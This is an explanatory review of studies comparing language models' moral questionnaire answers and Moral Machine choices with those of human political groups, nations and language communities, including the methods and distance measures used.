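# Whose morality do language models express? Comparisons with human populations on moral foundations and the Moral Machine

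## How can a model's moral judgments be compared with those of a population?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to continue text by training on an enormous amount of human writing, and they will answer most moral questions. Since 2022, researchers have given them the tests that moral psychologists give to people, to find out which people's answers theirs resemble. On one item, respondents rate their agreement with the statement "respect for authority is something all children need to learn" from 0 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Because a single rating reveals little, researchers combine thirty ratings into a profile, which they can compare with the average profiles of human groups such as American liberals or South Korean conservatives.

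The item comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Many of these comparisons use that questionnaire or its successor. The other main test is the Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018 that collected about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Researchers use the choices to estimate how much each attribute of the people in danger, such as age, affects their chance of being spared, and they can do the same with a model's choices.

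### Moral foundations theory

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004 to explain why moralities differ so much between societies yet share recurring themes. They argued that people judge right and wrong quickly and by intuition, and that these intuitions grow from a few concerns that are available to every society but weighted differently in each. The original five were care (suffering and cruelty), fairness (rights and just treatment), loyalty (duties to one's own group), authority (respect for leaders and traditions) and purity (disgust, chastity and the sacred). Older papers often call care "harm", loyalty "ingroup" and purity "sanctity". As an example of purity, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, mention Brahmins in India, who consider it wrong for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death,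 though people in Western cultures would not object.

Care and fairness are called the "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are called the "binding" foundations because they tie people into groups and institutions. Across four studies, *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) found that American liberals endorsed care and fairness well above the other three, while conservatives endorsed all five more evenly. A model that scores high on care and fairness and low on the rest therefore resembles American liberals, while one that scores about the same on all five resembles conservatives.

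Researchers dispute how deep the moral difference between liberals and conservatives goes. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale asked British and American respondents to compare moral violations, and the two political sides judged them similarly. They argue that people can rate abstract principles differently without having different intuitions. Most studies of models use the abstract ratings. A model that scores as liberal on them resembles liberals in how they describe their principles, but it might still judge particular cases as a conservative would.

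### The two questionnaires

The original questionnaire, or MFQ, has 30 scored items in two halves. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, for example whether someone acted unfairly. In the second, they rate their agreement with statements like the one about children and authority. Two extra items help detect careless respondents, since someone who rates skill at math as highly relevant to right and wrong is probably not reading the questions. Each of the five foundations has six items, and its score is their average, from 0 to 5. Someone who gives the six authority items 4, 3, 2, 5, 3 and 1 scores 3.0 on authority.

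The MFQ has known faults. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) examined answers from more than 11,000 people, found that five foundations fit them poorly, and proposed a better-fitting model with seven. The problems are worse outside the West. For instance, Atari and colleagues report that Iranians and Americans respond to the items in such different patterns that their raw scores can't be compared directly. The single fairness score also doesn't distinguish between wanting equal shares for all and wanting rewards in line with effort, and a person may want either or both.

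Atari and colleagues built the MFQ-2 to fix this. It splits fairness into equality and proportionality, giving six foundations with six statements each. It also drops the relevance half, which had made the scores less consistent. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). One equality statement is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and one proportionality statement is that harder workers should end up with more. Across 19 nations, equality and proportionality scores correlated only weakly (0.21 on average), so the split seems justified. Because the old scale starts at 0 and the new one at 1, distances on the two questionnaires are not directly comparable.

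The new questionnaire also addressed a long-standing concern that psychology draws most of its subjects from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. With samples of about 200 people per nation, Atari and colleagues found that people in nations culturally further from the United States tended to score higher on purity (a correlation of 0.43) and, less strongly, on loyalty (0.25). Average purity scores ranged from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt. Of all the foundations, purity was the most closely tied to cultural distance from the United States, but its averages are also the least safe to compare, because it alone failed the usual statistical threshold for whether items work the same way in every nation.

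The division into individualizing and binding foundations also did not appear in every country. Care and equality formed a separate group only in Ireland and New Zealand. In Peru, equality and purity separated from the rest, and in the other 16 nations all six foundations formed a single cluster. The label "binding" is reasonable for comparisons within the United States but questionable elsewhere.

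### Putting the questions to a model

A person fills in the questionnaire once, from top to bottom. With a model, earlier text in the prompt can affect the next answer, so researchers usually send one item per prompt and repeat the instructions each time. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) asked each MFQ item 50 times and kept the majority answer. The prompt contained an example, the sentence "The sky is blue" with a rating, and the researchers varied that rating so that it would not bias every answer in the same direction. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sent each MFQ-2 item 20 times, told the model to reply with only a number, and took the mean.

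The majority of a model's repeated answers can differ from their mean. Suppose a model answers 5 eleven times and 1 nine times. The majority answer is 5, but the mean is 3.2, a lukewarm view that the model never gave. Abdulhai and colleagues used the majority because a mean can be a number that no human respondent could have selected, but the majority doesn't show that the model was nearly split.

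The scoring can also mislead because all 30 items count in the same direction. A model that answered 3 to every item would have a flat profile and would look conservative by the 2009 finding. The item about math is a simple check for this, since a model whose answers depend on the content should rate it low.

Most models that the public uses have also gone through preference tuning, a later stage of training that uses human ratings of answers to shape how the model responds. Tuning can move a model's answers away from the text it first learned from, so the two stages may push its answers toward the views of different populations. Tuning can also make answers more uniform, in which case repeating a question adds little information. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed that tuned models answered with a confidence that made their spread of ratings unlike a human one.

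Some researchers use vignettes instead of questionnaires. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had models read 116 one-sentence descriptions of someone's conduct and rate how wrong it was from 0 to 4. In one, a student copies a classmate's exam answers. These ratings are closer to the concrete judgments that Blumenau and Lauderdale care about.

### Default answers, personas and estimates

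Studies that all report how well a model "matches" a population may have asked it quite different things.

A model's default answers are the ones it gives when the prompt contains no identity or political view. Researchers compare the profile of these answers with the profiles of several populations to find the closest match. This comparison is the most relevant to ordinary users, who rarely state their nationality or politics before asking for advice.

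A persona prompt instructs the model to answer as a member of a named group. Abdulhai and colleagues used sentences such as "You are politically liberal." Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, assigned models the perspectives of 19 countries and collected 50 sets of answers for each. These answers should be compared only with those of the named group. The comparison matters most to social scientists who hope to use models as stand-ins for survey respondents.

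Researchers can also ask a model to estimate what a group believes, without asking it to role-play. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and checked the estimates against survey answers from 90,802 people.

Doing well at one of these tasks does not imply doing well at the others, as results from people suggest. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012), 2,212 Americans filled in the MFQ, sometimes for themselves and sometimes as a "typical" liberal or conservative would. They guessed the direction of the differences correctly but greatly overestimated their size. Liberals and conservatives differed by an average of 0.57 points per foundation, while the guesses put them 1.41 apart, more than the gap between self-described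 extreme liberals and conservatives (0.98). On the care items in the relevance half, conservatives actually averaged 3.43, but respondents guessed 2.46. Liberals were the least accurate about both sides, so being liberal did not make respondents better at describing the typical liberal.

Answering as a member of a group is also a different task from estimating the group's average. Egyptians in the MFQ-2 study averaged 4.19 on purity, with a standard deviation of 0.63. A model that estimates this average well should return about 4.2 every time, but if it answers 200 times as an Egyptian, its answers should vary as Egyptians' answers do. If it returned 4.2 every time, it would fail to reproduce the differences among Egyptians, even though its average would be right.

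A model whose ratings never change with the prompt could closely match one population by default, but it would fail when given the persona of a population with different views. Another model could shift convincingly for each persona but return to one group's views when it isn't assigned one. Abdulhai and colleagues even found that telling one version of GPT-3 to be conservative moved its answers further from those of real conservatives.

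### Measures of closeness

Whichever question the researchers ask, they end up with two lists of numbers and must measure how close they are. The simplest measure, which Abdulhai and colleagues used, is the sum of absolute differences, which adds up the gaps between the two scores on each foundation, ignoring sign. Euclidean distance squares each gap before adding and then takes the square root, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones with the same total.

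Cosine similarity works on another principle. It treats each profile as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. For profiles *a* and *b*, the formula multiplies the scores foundation by foundation, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

A cosine of 1 means that two profiles point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Since ratings are never negative, raw profiles all point in roughly the same direction, and their cosines are close to 1. To correct for this, researchers first centre each profile by subtracting the respondent's own average rating from every score. The centred scores show which concerns the respondent rates above or below that average. Haslett and colleagues centred the ratings and also divided them by their standard deviation,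 which does not change the cosine. They compared all 36 items of the MFQ-2 instead of the six foundation scores.

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Group L | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Group C | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

The model differs from group L by 1 on every foundation, for a sum of 5. Its differences from group C are 1.5, 2, 0, 0.5 and 0, for a sum of 4, so the model is nearer to C by absolute differences. By Euclidean distance it is nearer to L (2.24 from L, 2.55 from C), because squaring gives more weight to the difference of 2 on fairness.

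Centring each profile, by subtracting its average from its scores, changes which population the model most resembles, even though the answers are the same. The model's average is 3.8, which leaves 1.2, 1.2, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.8. Group L's average is 2.8, and subtracting it leaves the same numbers, so the cosine between the two is 1.00. Group C's average is 3.2, which leaves 0.3, −0.2, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.2, and its cosine with the model is 0.17. On this measure, the model matches L perfectly and has little similarity to C.

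The right measure depends on whether the overall level of a person's ratings reflects how strongly they hold moral concerns. In the MFQ-2 data, Japan had the lowest average of the 19 nations on five of the six foundations. Japanese respondents may hold nearly every moral concern less strongly, in which case centring removes a real difference. Or they may avoid the top of the scale, in which case centring is the better choice, because absolute differences would treat a difference in how people use the scale as a moral difference between them and the model.

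Centring works poorly for flat profiles, which the theory predicts for conservatives. Group C's centred scores are all within 0.3 of zero, so small changes in its scores can change the cosine considerably. Raising its care score by half a point, to 4, increases the cosine with the model from 0.17 to 0.41. For a completely flat profile, the cosine is undefined.

When Haslett and colleagues tested their measure on people, they found that the average Chinese answers to the MFQ-2 were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese respondents. This could happen if Americans agree more with one another, since almost any sensible profile would then be closer to them. A model that leans American by this measure may lean no further than the Chinese average does, so the team compared each model's lean with that of the Chinese average.

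## Whose questionnaire answers do the models' default answers resemble?

Researchers have compared models' default answers with those of political groups, mostly American, and of whole nations. The results for political groups conflict, while the national studies agree more and find that the models' answers are closest to those of Western countries, though even there the resemblance is loose.

### GPT-3 and PaLM

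In an early political comparison, released in 2023 and published in 2024, Abdulhai and colleagues gave the MFQ to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. These models are long out of date, but the study shows that a conclusion about a model's politics can rest on very small differences.

The human profiles came from 1,613 anonymous internet users, 7,226 American college students and 478 South Korean college students. Each sample contained self-described liberals, moderates and conservatives, which gave nine groups. The distances below are sums of absolute differences.

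| Model | Nearest group | Distance | Next nearest group | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | Anonymous conservatives | 1.230 | Anonymous moderates | 1.483 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | Korean moderates | 1.817 | Korean liberals | 1.833 |
| GPT-3 Curie | Korean conservatives | 3.500 | American moderates | 3.750 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | American conservatives | 2.600 | Anonymous conservatives | 3.230 |
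| PaLM | Korean conservatives | 0.900 | Korean moderates | 0.933 |

Four of the five models gave answers closest to those of a conservative group. Abdulhai and colleagues suggested that the training data had a slight conservative bias, and that preference tuning might have corrected it in DaVinci3.

Some of the margins are so small that one different answer out of thirty could have changed which group was nearest. PaLM was nearer to Korean conservatives than to Korean moderates by 0.033, and DaVinci3 was nearer to Korean moderates than to Korean liberals by 0.016. Changing one of a foundation's six answers by one point moves that foundation's score by 0.17.

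The data show that these models did not answer like American liberals, but they don't reliably show whether the models were closer to conservatives or to moderates. In both the anonymous and the American student samples, all five models were further from liberals than from moderates or conservatives. DaVinci2's distance from anonymous liberals was 4.033, more than three times its distance from anonymous conservatives. DaVinci2 also scored fairly evenly across the foundations, which by itself makes a profile look conservative.

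To test whether context affected the scores, the team placed 50 random passages of book dialogue before the questionnaire, one at a time. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores hardly changed, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores varied less overall. The profiles therefore probably didn't result from one particular prompt. But the team reported only the spread of the scores, not whether the nearest group changed, and a small spread can reorder groups that are 0.03 apart.

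Abdulhai and colleagues cautioned that GPT-3 might have learned from text that included questionnaires completed mostly by conservatives, in which case its scores would be weak evidence of how it answers on other subjects. They also thought that comparisons of tuned models with people needed more investigation.

### Later political comparisons

Two papers from late 2025 tested newer models and got different results. Kirgis compared 21 models from six companies with a nationally representative American sample, using the one-sentence vignettes. On average, the models leaned liberal, judging violations of care and fairness more harshly than the Americans did and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. For almost every company, this lean was stronger in the larger and more capable models, which were further from the human average.

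The models differed most from people on loyalty. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis suggests this may be because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train their models to value, but did not test this explanation.

Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025, *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*) used statements from the 2009 study of liberals and conservatives, such as "Loyalty to one's group is more important than individual concerns." They pooled the answers of four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and concluded that the default answers matched neither side. The models agreed with nearly every statement more strongly than people did, and their averages were higher than those of both groups on all five foundations.

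In their data, the models nevertheless resemble conservatives more than liberals. The models scored above conservatives by a fairly even amount, from 0.48 points on authority to 0.97 on fairness, while their excess over liberals ranged from 0.18 on care to 1.70 on purity. After centring, the models' profile has nearly the same shape as the conservative one. Centring is safer here because the paper describes a scale from 1 to 6 but prints a prompt with a scale from 0 to 5, so scoring might account for part of the uniform difference.

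The newer studies therefore neither fully confirm the conservative result nor reverse it. The age of the models can't fully explain the conflict, since both studies tested Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the tasks and the human samples differed. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues asked for agreement with general statements and compared the models with liberal and conservative volunteers from a 2009 paper, while Kirgis asked about particular acts and compared the models with the average American. A model could agree that soldiers should obey orders and still see little wrong with a girl taking the car against her father's wishes. Blumenau and Lauderdale described the same gap between principles and cases in people.

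### Chinese and American models

Most early evidence on national values came from models made by American companies. If a model's values came from the country where it was built, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues tested this with ten Chinese models (including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) and ten American ones (including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini).

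The team used two questionnaires. The first was the MFQ-2, answered by 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents. The second was a set of 19 items from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs, answered by 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. On these items, respondents rate actions such as divorce, euthanasia and accepting a bribe from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The team measured similarity by the cosine between centred answers.

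On both questionnaires, the models' answers were more like those of Americans than those of Chinese respondents, wherever the models came from. On the MFQ-2, their average cosine similarity was about 0.175 higher with Americans than with Chinese respondents, and there was no sign that this gap was smaller for Chinese models. On the World Values Survey items, the gap was about 0.3, and only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. This second comparison leaves out five of the twenty models because they refused to answer some items, such as the one on abortion.

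Haslett and colleagues then had each model answer in English and in Chinese, with a Chinese persona, an American persona or none. When the language of the prompt matched the respondents' nationality, similarity rose by 0.017 on the MFQ-2 and 0.042 on the World Values Survey items. A matching persona added 0.014 and 0.038. These effects are consistent, but most of the gap remains even when they are combined.

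On the MFQ-2, even the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so the raw gap somewhat overstates the models' American lean. All twenty models still leaned substantially further toward Americans than the average Chinese answer did. On the World Values Survey items, the average Chinese answer was closer to Chinese individuals. The models' American lean is therefore real on both questionnaires.

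The team also removed parts of each questionnaire to see which ones caused the lean. On the MFQ-2 it was care, which accounted for about a third of the gap. Americans and models rated care above every other foundation, while Chinese respondents gave it only average ratings. Loyalty and authority brought the models closer to Chinese respondents, so the models' resemblance to Americans did not come from rejecting the binding foundations. This fits the conservative shape in the data of Smith-Vaniz and colleagues. On the World Values Survey, the models and Americans considered homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable.

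Haslett and colleagues could only speculate about the causes. About half of the text on the web is in English, and some Chinese companies may have trained their models on the output of American models. Developers also tune models to be harmless, which could raise the models' ratings on care in both countries.

### Comparisons with many nations

A study of two countries can show that models are closer to Americans than to Chinese people, but not whether they are closer still to some other nation. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared a GPT model with 94,278 people in 65 nations. They used far more of the World Values Survey, including questions on politics, religion and trust, and sampled 1,000 of the model's answers to each question.

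The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. For each nation, the team correlated the model's answers with the average human answers. This correlation was weaker in nations that were culturally further from the United States (r = −0.70 across 49 nations) and stronger in richer ones (r = 0.85 with the logarithm of income per person).

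Such a strong trend does not mean that the model answered like a typical American. When the team reduced the survey to its main dimensions of variation, the model was an outlier from every nation on the third and fourth dimensions. Its nearest neighbours were Western, but it was some distance from them too. Haslett and colleagues found similar results. The average cosine similarity between a model and an individual person was only about 0.21 on the MFQ-2 and 0.43 on the World Values Survey items.

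Newer models show the same pattern. In 2026 The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models, as Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) reports. Condensed concepts' *Measuring the social, ethical, and political values of different AI models* describes the magazine's map of the models and the world's populations, which has two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival, or communal, values to self-expression. Most models fell in the secular, self-expressive part of the map, and The Economist concluded that their values are very different from most people's.

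### The language of the prompt

The evidence shows that the language of a question changes a model's answers but doesn't reliably bring them closer to those of the people who speak that language. This matters for people who don't speak English, since they usually question a model in their own language.

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, 100 times in each. Language had a significant effect on every foundation. All four models rated care, loyalty and purity higher in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. GPT-4o-mini averaged 3.47 on purity in the first group of languages and 3.21 in the second. Among people, loyalty and purity tend to rise with cultural distance from the United States, so the models showed roughly the opposite pattern on these two foundations. The grouping is crude because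 it counts Russian and Spanish as WEIRD languages.

Aksoy also compared the models with 100 people for each of six languages. The two GPT models were closest to people overall, and GPT-4o-mini did not differ significantly from them on loyalty or authority. This result pools the languages, so errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The models were closest to people in English and deviated more in Arabic and Japanese.

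Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, covered many more countries but only one model, GPT-4o-mini. They asked it 13 questions about what is justifiable, in the languages that survey interviewers had used in each country. Its answers were closest to those of the local population in English-speaking and Western European countries. Switching languages also did not reproduce the differences between countries, and Western and non-Western countries were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys.

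The effect depended on the subject. The model condemned tax cheating and bribery almost equally in every language, and more strongly than people did. On homosexuality, abortion and divorce, its answers stayed within the range typical of Western countries. Its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the error on sexual and medical questions. The results section describes the model as stricter than people in non-Western countries, but the discussion describes its answers as shifting toward the more accepting views of the West.

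The language of the questions can still matter more than which company made the model. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 World Values Survey questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. Haslett and colleagues also found a larger effect for language than for country of origin. Both effects were small compared with the models' overall tendency to answer like Americans.

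Results were similar in a test with concrete dilemmas. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models in six languages. One of its datasets contains dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged, so translation could not distort the results. The models agreed most with the English speakers, scoring 0.75 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. They scored 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Part of the gap between English and Hindi could come from the models' weaker command of Hindi rather than a difference in values.

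### Are the questionnaires valid for models?

These comparisons matter less if a model's ratings of general statements don't predict its judgments of particular cases. Nunes and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, gave models both the MFQ and the vignettes and, according to Kirgis's summary, found significant inconsistencies between the two. This objection is serious because users who ask for advice usually have a particular case in mind. But people's judgments also diverge from their principles, so the fair standard is how well people's questionnaire scores predict their ratings of the vignettes.

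Some evidence links the scores to behaviour. Abdulhai and colleagues found that prompts which changed GPT-3's MFQ scores also changed how much it gave in a simulated donation request. However, a prompt could change both without the scores predicting the donations, and the experiment did not test whether default scores predict default behaviour.

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave the vignettes to six models in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* and found that moral profiles were mostly stable across repeated tests and across models. Kirgis found that models that judged loyalty violations harshly also tended to judge authority and purity violations harshly, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that care and fairness go together, but they were not strongly related. Care was instead related to authority and purity, perhaps because every company trains its models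 to avoid toxic output. A high care score may therefore mean something different in a model than in a person.

Farid and colleagues tested whether the moral profiles of the people who judged the dilemmas, as measured by the MFQ-2, predicted the models' choices. Care did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and no foundation predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. The team also gave the models the original MFQ but put little weight on the answers, because earlier work had found such direct answers unreliable.

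In *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues distrust direct questions because human norms may have leaked into the training data and small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. They propose instead studying which words a model associates with each other, since such associations reflect moral reasoning in people.

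Another problem is that researchers often have to press a model for a number. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues revised their instructions until Claude stopped refusing or adding justifications. Aksoy's instructions banned words such as "cannot", "unable" and "however". These ratings are default answers in that the prompt assigned no identity, but an ordinary user asking the same question might get a refusal or a discussion of both sides. Even when Haslett and colleagues asked only for a number, five models refused some World Values Survey items in all 20 attempts. A comparison of ratings can't include those refusals, although they were the models' default answers.

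## Do models choose as people do in the Moral Machine?

The Moral Machine measures choices in particular cases, unlike the questionnaires. In the clearest dilemmas, most models choose as most people do, saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. But the models' preferences are often stronger than people's, and they differ from people's on other attributes. At least two models reversed their preference for saving more people when another team presented the task differently.

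### The human experiment

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website, launched in June 2016, where visitors decide whether a self-driving car whose brakes have failed should stay on course or swerve. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The paper reports 39.61 million such decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

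The dilemmas vary nine attributes. Six describe the characters: their species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the car has to swerve to save them, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session has 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character attributes and one that is entirely random. Because the site randomizes the situation, researchers can separate the effect of age from that of jaywalking, for example.

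People's strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice*, a paper on public attitudes to new technologies, lists the other six from strongest to weakest: sparing the law-abiding, people of high status, the fit, women and pedestrians, and letting the car stay on course.

The strength of these preferences varied by country. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster contains many East Asian and Islamic countries, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference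 for humans over pets and an unusually strong preference for women.

The sample was self-selected, so it doesn't represent the population of any country. Awad and colleagues thought it probably resembled the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars. Almost 493,000 visitors also gave demographic details in a survey, and splitting them by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion didn't reverse any of the average preferences. The skew in the sample is therefore more likely to distort the strength of the preferences than their direction.

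### How the AMCE measures a preference

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of an attribute is the probability of being spared with it minus the probability of being spared with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. If people spare the humans in 80% of forced choices between humans and pets, they spare the pets in 20%, so the AMCE is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An AMCE of 0 means that the attribute makes no difference, and a negative one means that characters with the opposite attribute are spared more often. For age, people's AMCE is 0.49 in favour of the young.

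A human AMCE combines how strongly individuals feel with how much they disagree. Suppose 80% of people always save the humans and 20% always save the pets. The AMCE is 0.6, although no individual has a moderate preference. A model that always sides with the majority scores 1.0. A model that saves the humans only 60% of the time is nearly indifferent between humans and pets, and it scores 0.2. Both models are 0.4 away from the human AMCE, even though the first agrees with most people in every case.

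A large distance between a model and people can therefore arise because the model doesn't reproduce their disagreements, rather than because it expresses different values. Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is used for. A model that stands in for a population should reproduce its disagreements, but one that advises an individual has no obvious reason to recommend saving the pets one time in five.

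### Four models and the world average

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the dilemmas into text and asked four models which of two cases was "better for autonomous driving". GPT-4 answered 10,000 dilemmas and the others 50,000 each. As in the other studies in this section, the models gave their default answers.

| Model | Clear choices | Three strongest preferences |
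|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | Larger groups, humans, women |
| GPT-4 | 95% | Humans, larger groups, the law-abiding |
| PaLM 2 | Almost 100% | Pedestrians, humans, women |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 80% | Larger groups, higher status, passengers |

Most of the models shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. The exceptions were Llama 2, which was nearly neutral between humans and pets, and PaLM 2, which slightly preferred saving fewer people. All except Llama 2 slightly preferred saving the less fit, whereas people prefer saving the fit. Most of GPT-4's preferences were in the same direction as people's but stronger, especially those for saving humans, larger groups and people obeying the law.

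Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain its unusual choices. It often answered that fewer people would die, even when the two groups were the same size or when it had just sacrificed the larger one. These explanations were false, so we can't rely on them to learn why it made the choices. But such errors suggest that PaLM 2 may have lost track of who would die in each case. If so, its preference for smaller groups was a reading error, not a moral difference.

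Takemoto suggested that Western training data might have caused the models' exaggerated preferences, because people in individualistic cultures care more about saving the larger number. This is a conjecture, since the study compared the models only with the world average, not with individual countries or clusters. The Western lean in the questionnaire answers makes it plausible, but the human data only partly support it. Takemoto also used it to explain the models' strong preference for saving women, but among people that preference is especially strong in the Southern cluster, not the Western one.

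### Larger and newer models

A larger follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), tested 52 models and measured the Euclidean distance between each model's nine AMCEs and those of people worldwide. The closest was a version of GPT-4, at 0.6. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

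A model that chose at random would have AMCEs of 0 and, by the human figures used in these studies, would be at a distance of roughly 1.0 to 1.2 from people. The typical open model was therefore no closer to people than a random one would be. That doesn't necessarily mean it chose at random, since it may have strong preferences that are more extreme than people's or opposite to them.

Among the open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people (a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance). The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama were 0.7 to 0.8 away from people, while most of the small ones were further than 1.0. Updates did not reliably bring models closer. Claude Sonnet's distance fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama's rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1, and most of the GPT-4o models were further from people than GPT-4.

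The results for the GPT-4o models also complicate the conjecture about Western data. Their AMCE for age was only about 0.2, less than half the human figure. Among people, a weak preference for sparing the young is typical of the Eastern cluster. A model can thus resemble one region on one attribute and a different region on another.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the work to 75 model configurations, with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Distance from people (*D*) fell with size (*S*) roughly as a power law:

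*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

Making a model ten times larger reduces its distance from people's choices by about 21%, so halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people than others of their size, and this advantage was greatest among small models. Release date made no difference after accounting for size and model family, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

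The study calls closeness to people "alignment", but it again measures this against the worldwide average, and Takemoto notes that most of the human participants were from Western countries. Larger models tend to be closer to that average, but the trend doesn't show whether they get there by correcting preferences that pointed the wrong way or by moderating ones that were too strong.

### Languages and countries

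*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) put 460 dilemmas to 19 models in each of 107 languages and compared their choices with human data from 130 countries. The comparison covered only the six character attributes. For each attribute, the study recorded how often a model spared one side, such as the humans, the larger group or the women. A model's score is the Euclidean distance between its six rates and the human ones, and ranges from 0, for perfect agreement, to 2.45.

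Few models made choices close to people's. Only three, all versions of Llama, had a distance from human preferences below 0.6, and the closest was Llama 3.1 70B at 0.55. GPT-4 scored 0.81, and GPT-4o Mini was furthest away at 1.45. Jin and colleagues attribute GPT-4o Mini's score mainly to its nearly all-or-nothing choices, such as saving humans over pets every time. That can't fully explain the score, because a model that always sides with the human majority can be off by at most 0.5 on each attribute, which limits its overall distance to 1.22. GPT-4o Mini must also have sided with the minority on at least one attribute.

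Larger models were not consistently closer to people in this test. Qwen 2 scored 0.77 with 7 billion parameters and 1.20 with 72 billion, and the smallest Gemma 2 was closer to people than the largest. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found the reverse for Gemma 2. The two teams used different attributes, prompts and languages, so larger models may be closer to people only in Takemoto's version of the task.

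For every model, the correlation between a language's number of speakers and the model's score in it was close to zero, even though widely spoken languages supply more training text. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, but 0.37 in Luxembourgish. In the questionnaire studies, by contrast, models were usually closest to people in English.

The human data are sorted by country and the models' answers by language, and the two don't match neatly, so we can't conclude that Llama is closer to people in China than to Americans. For countries with several languages, Jin and colleagues describe averaging the model's scores in those languages, weighted by how many people in the country speak each one. Belgium's score, for example, would combine Dutch, French and German. But they say in the appendix that the main analysis does not use this mapping,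 so it is unclear whose choices the English score refers to.

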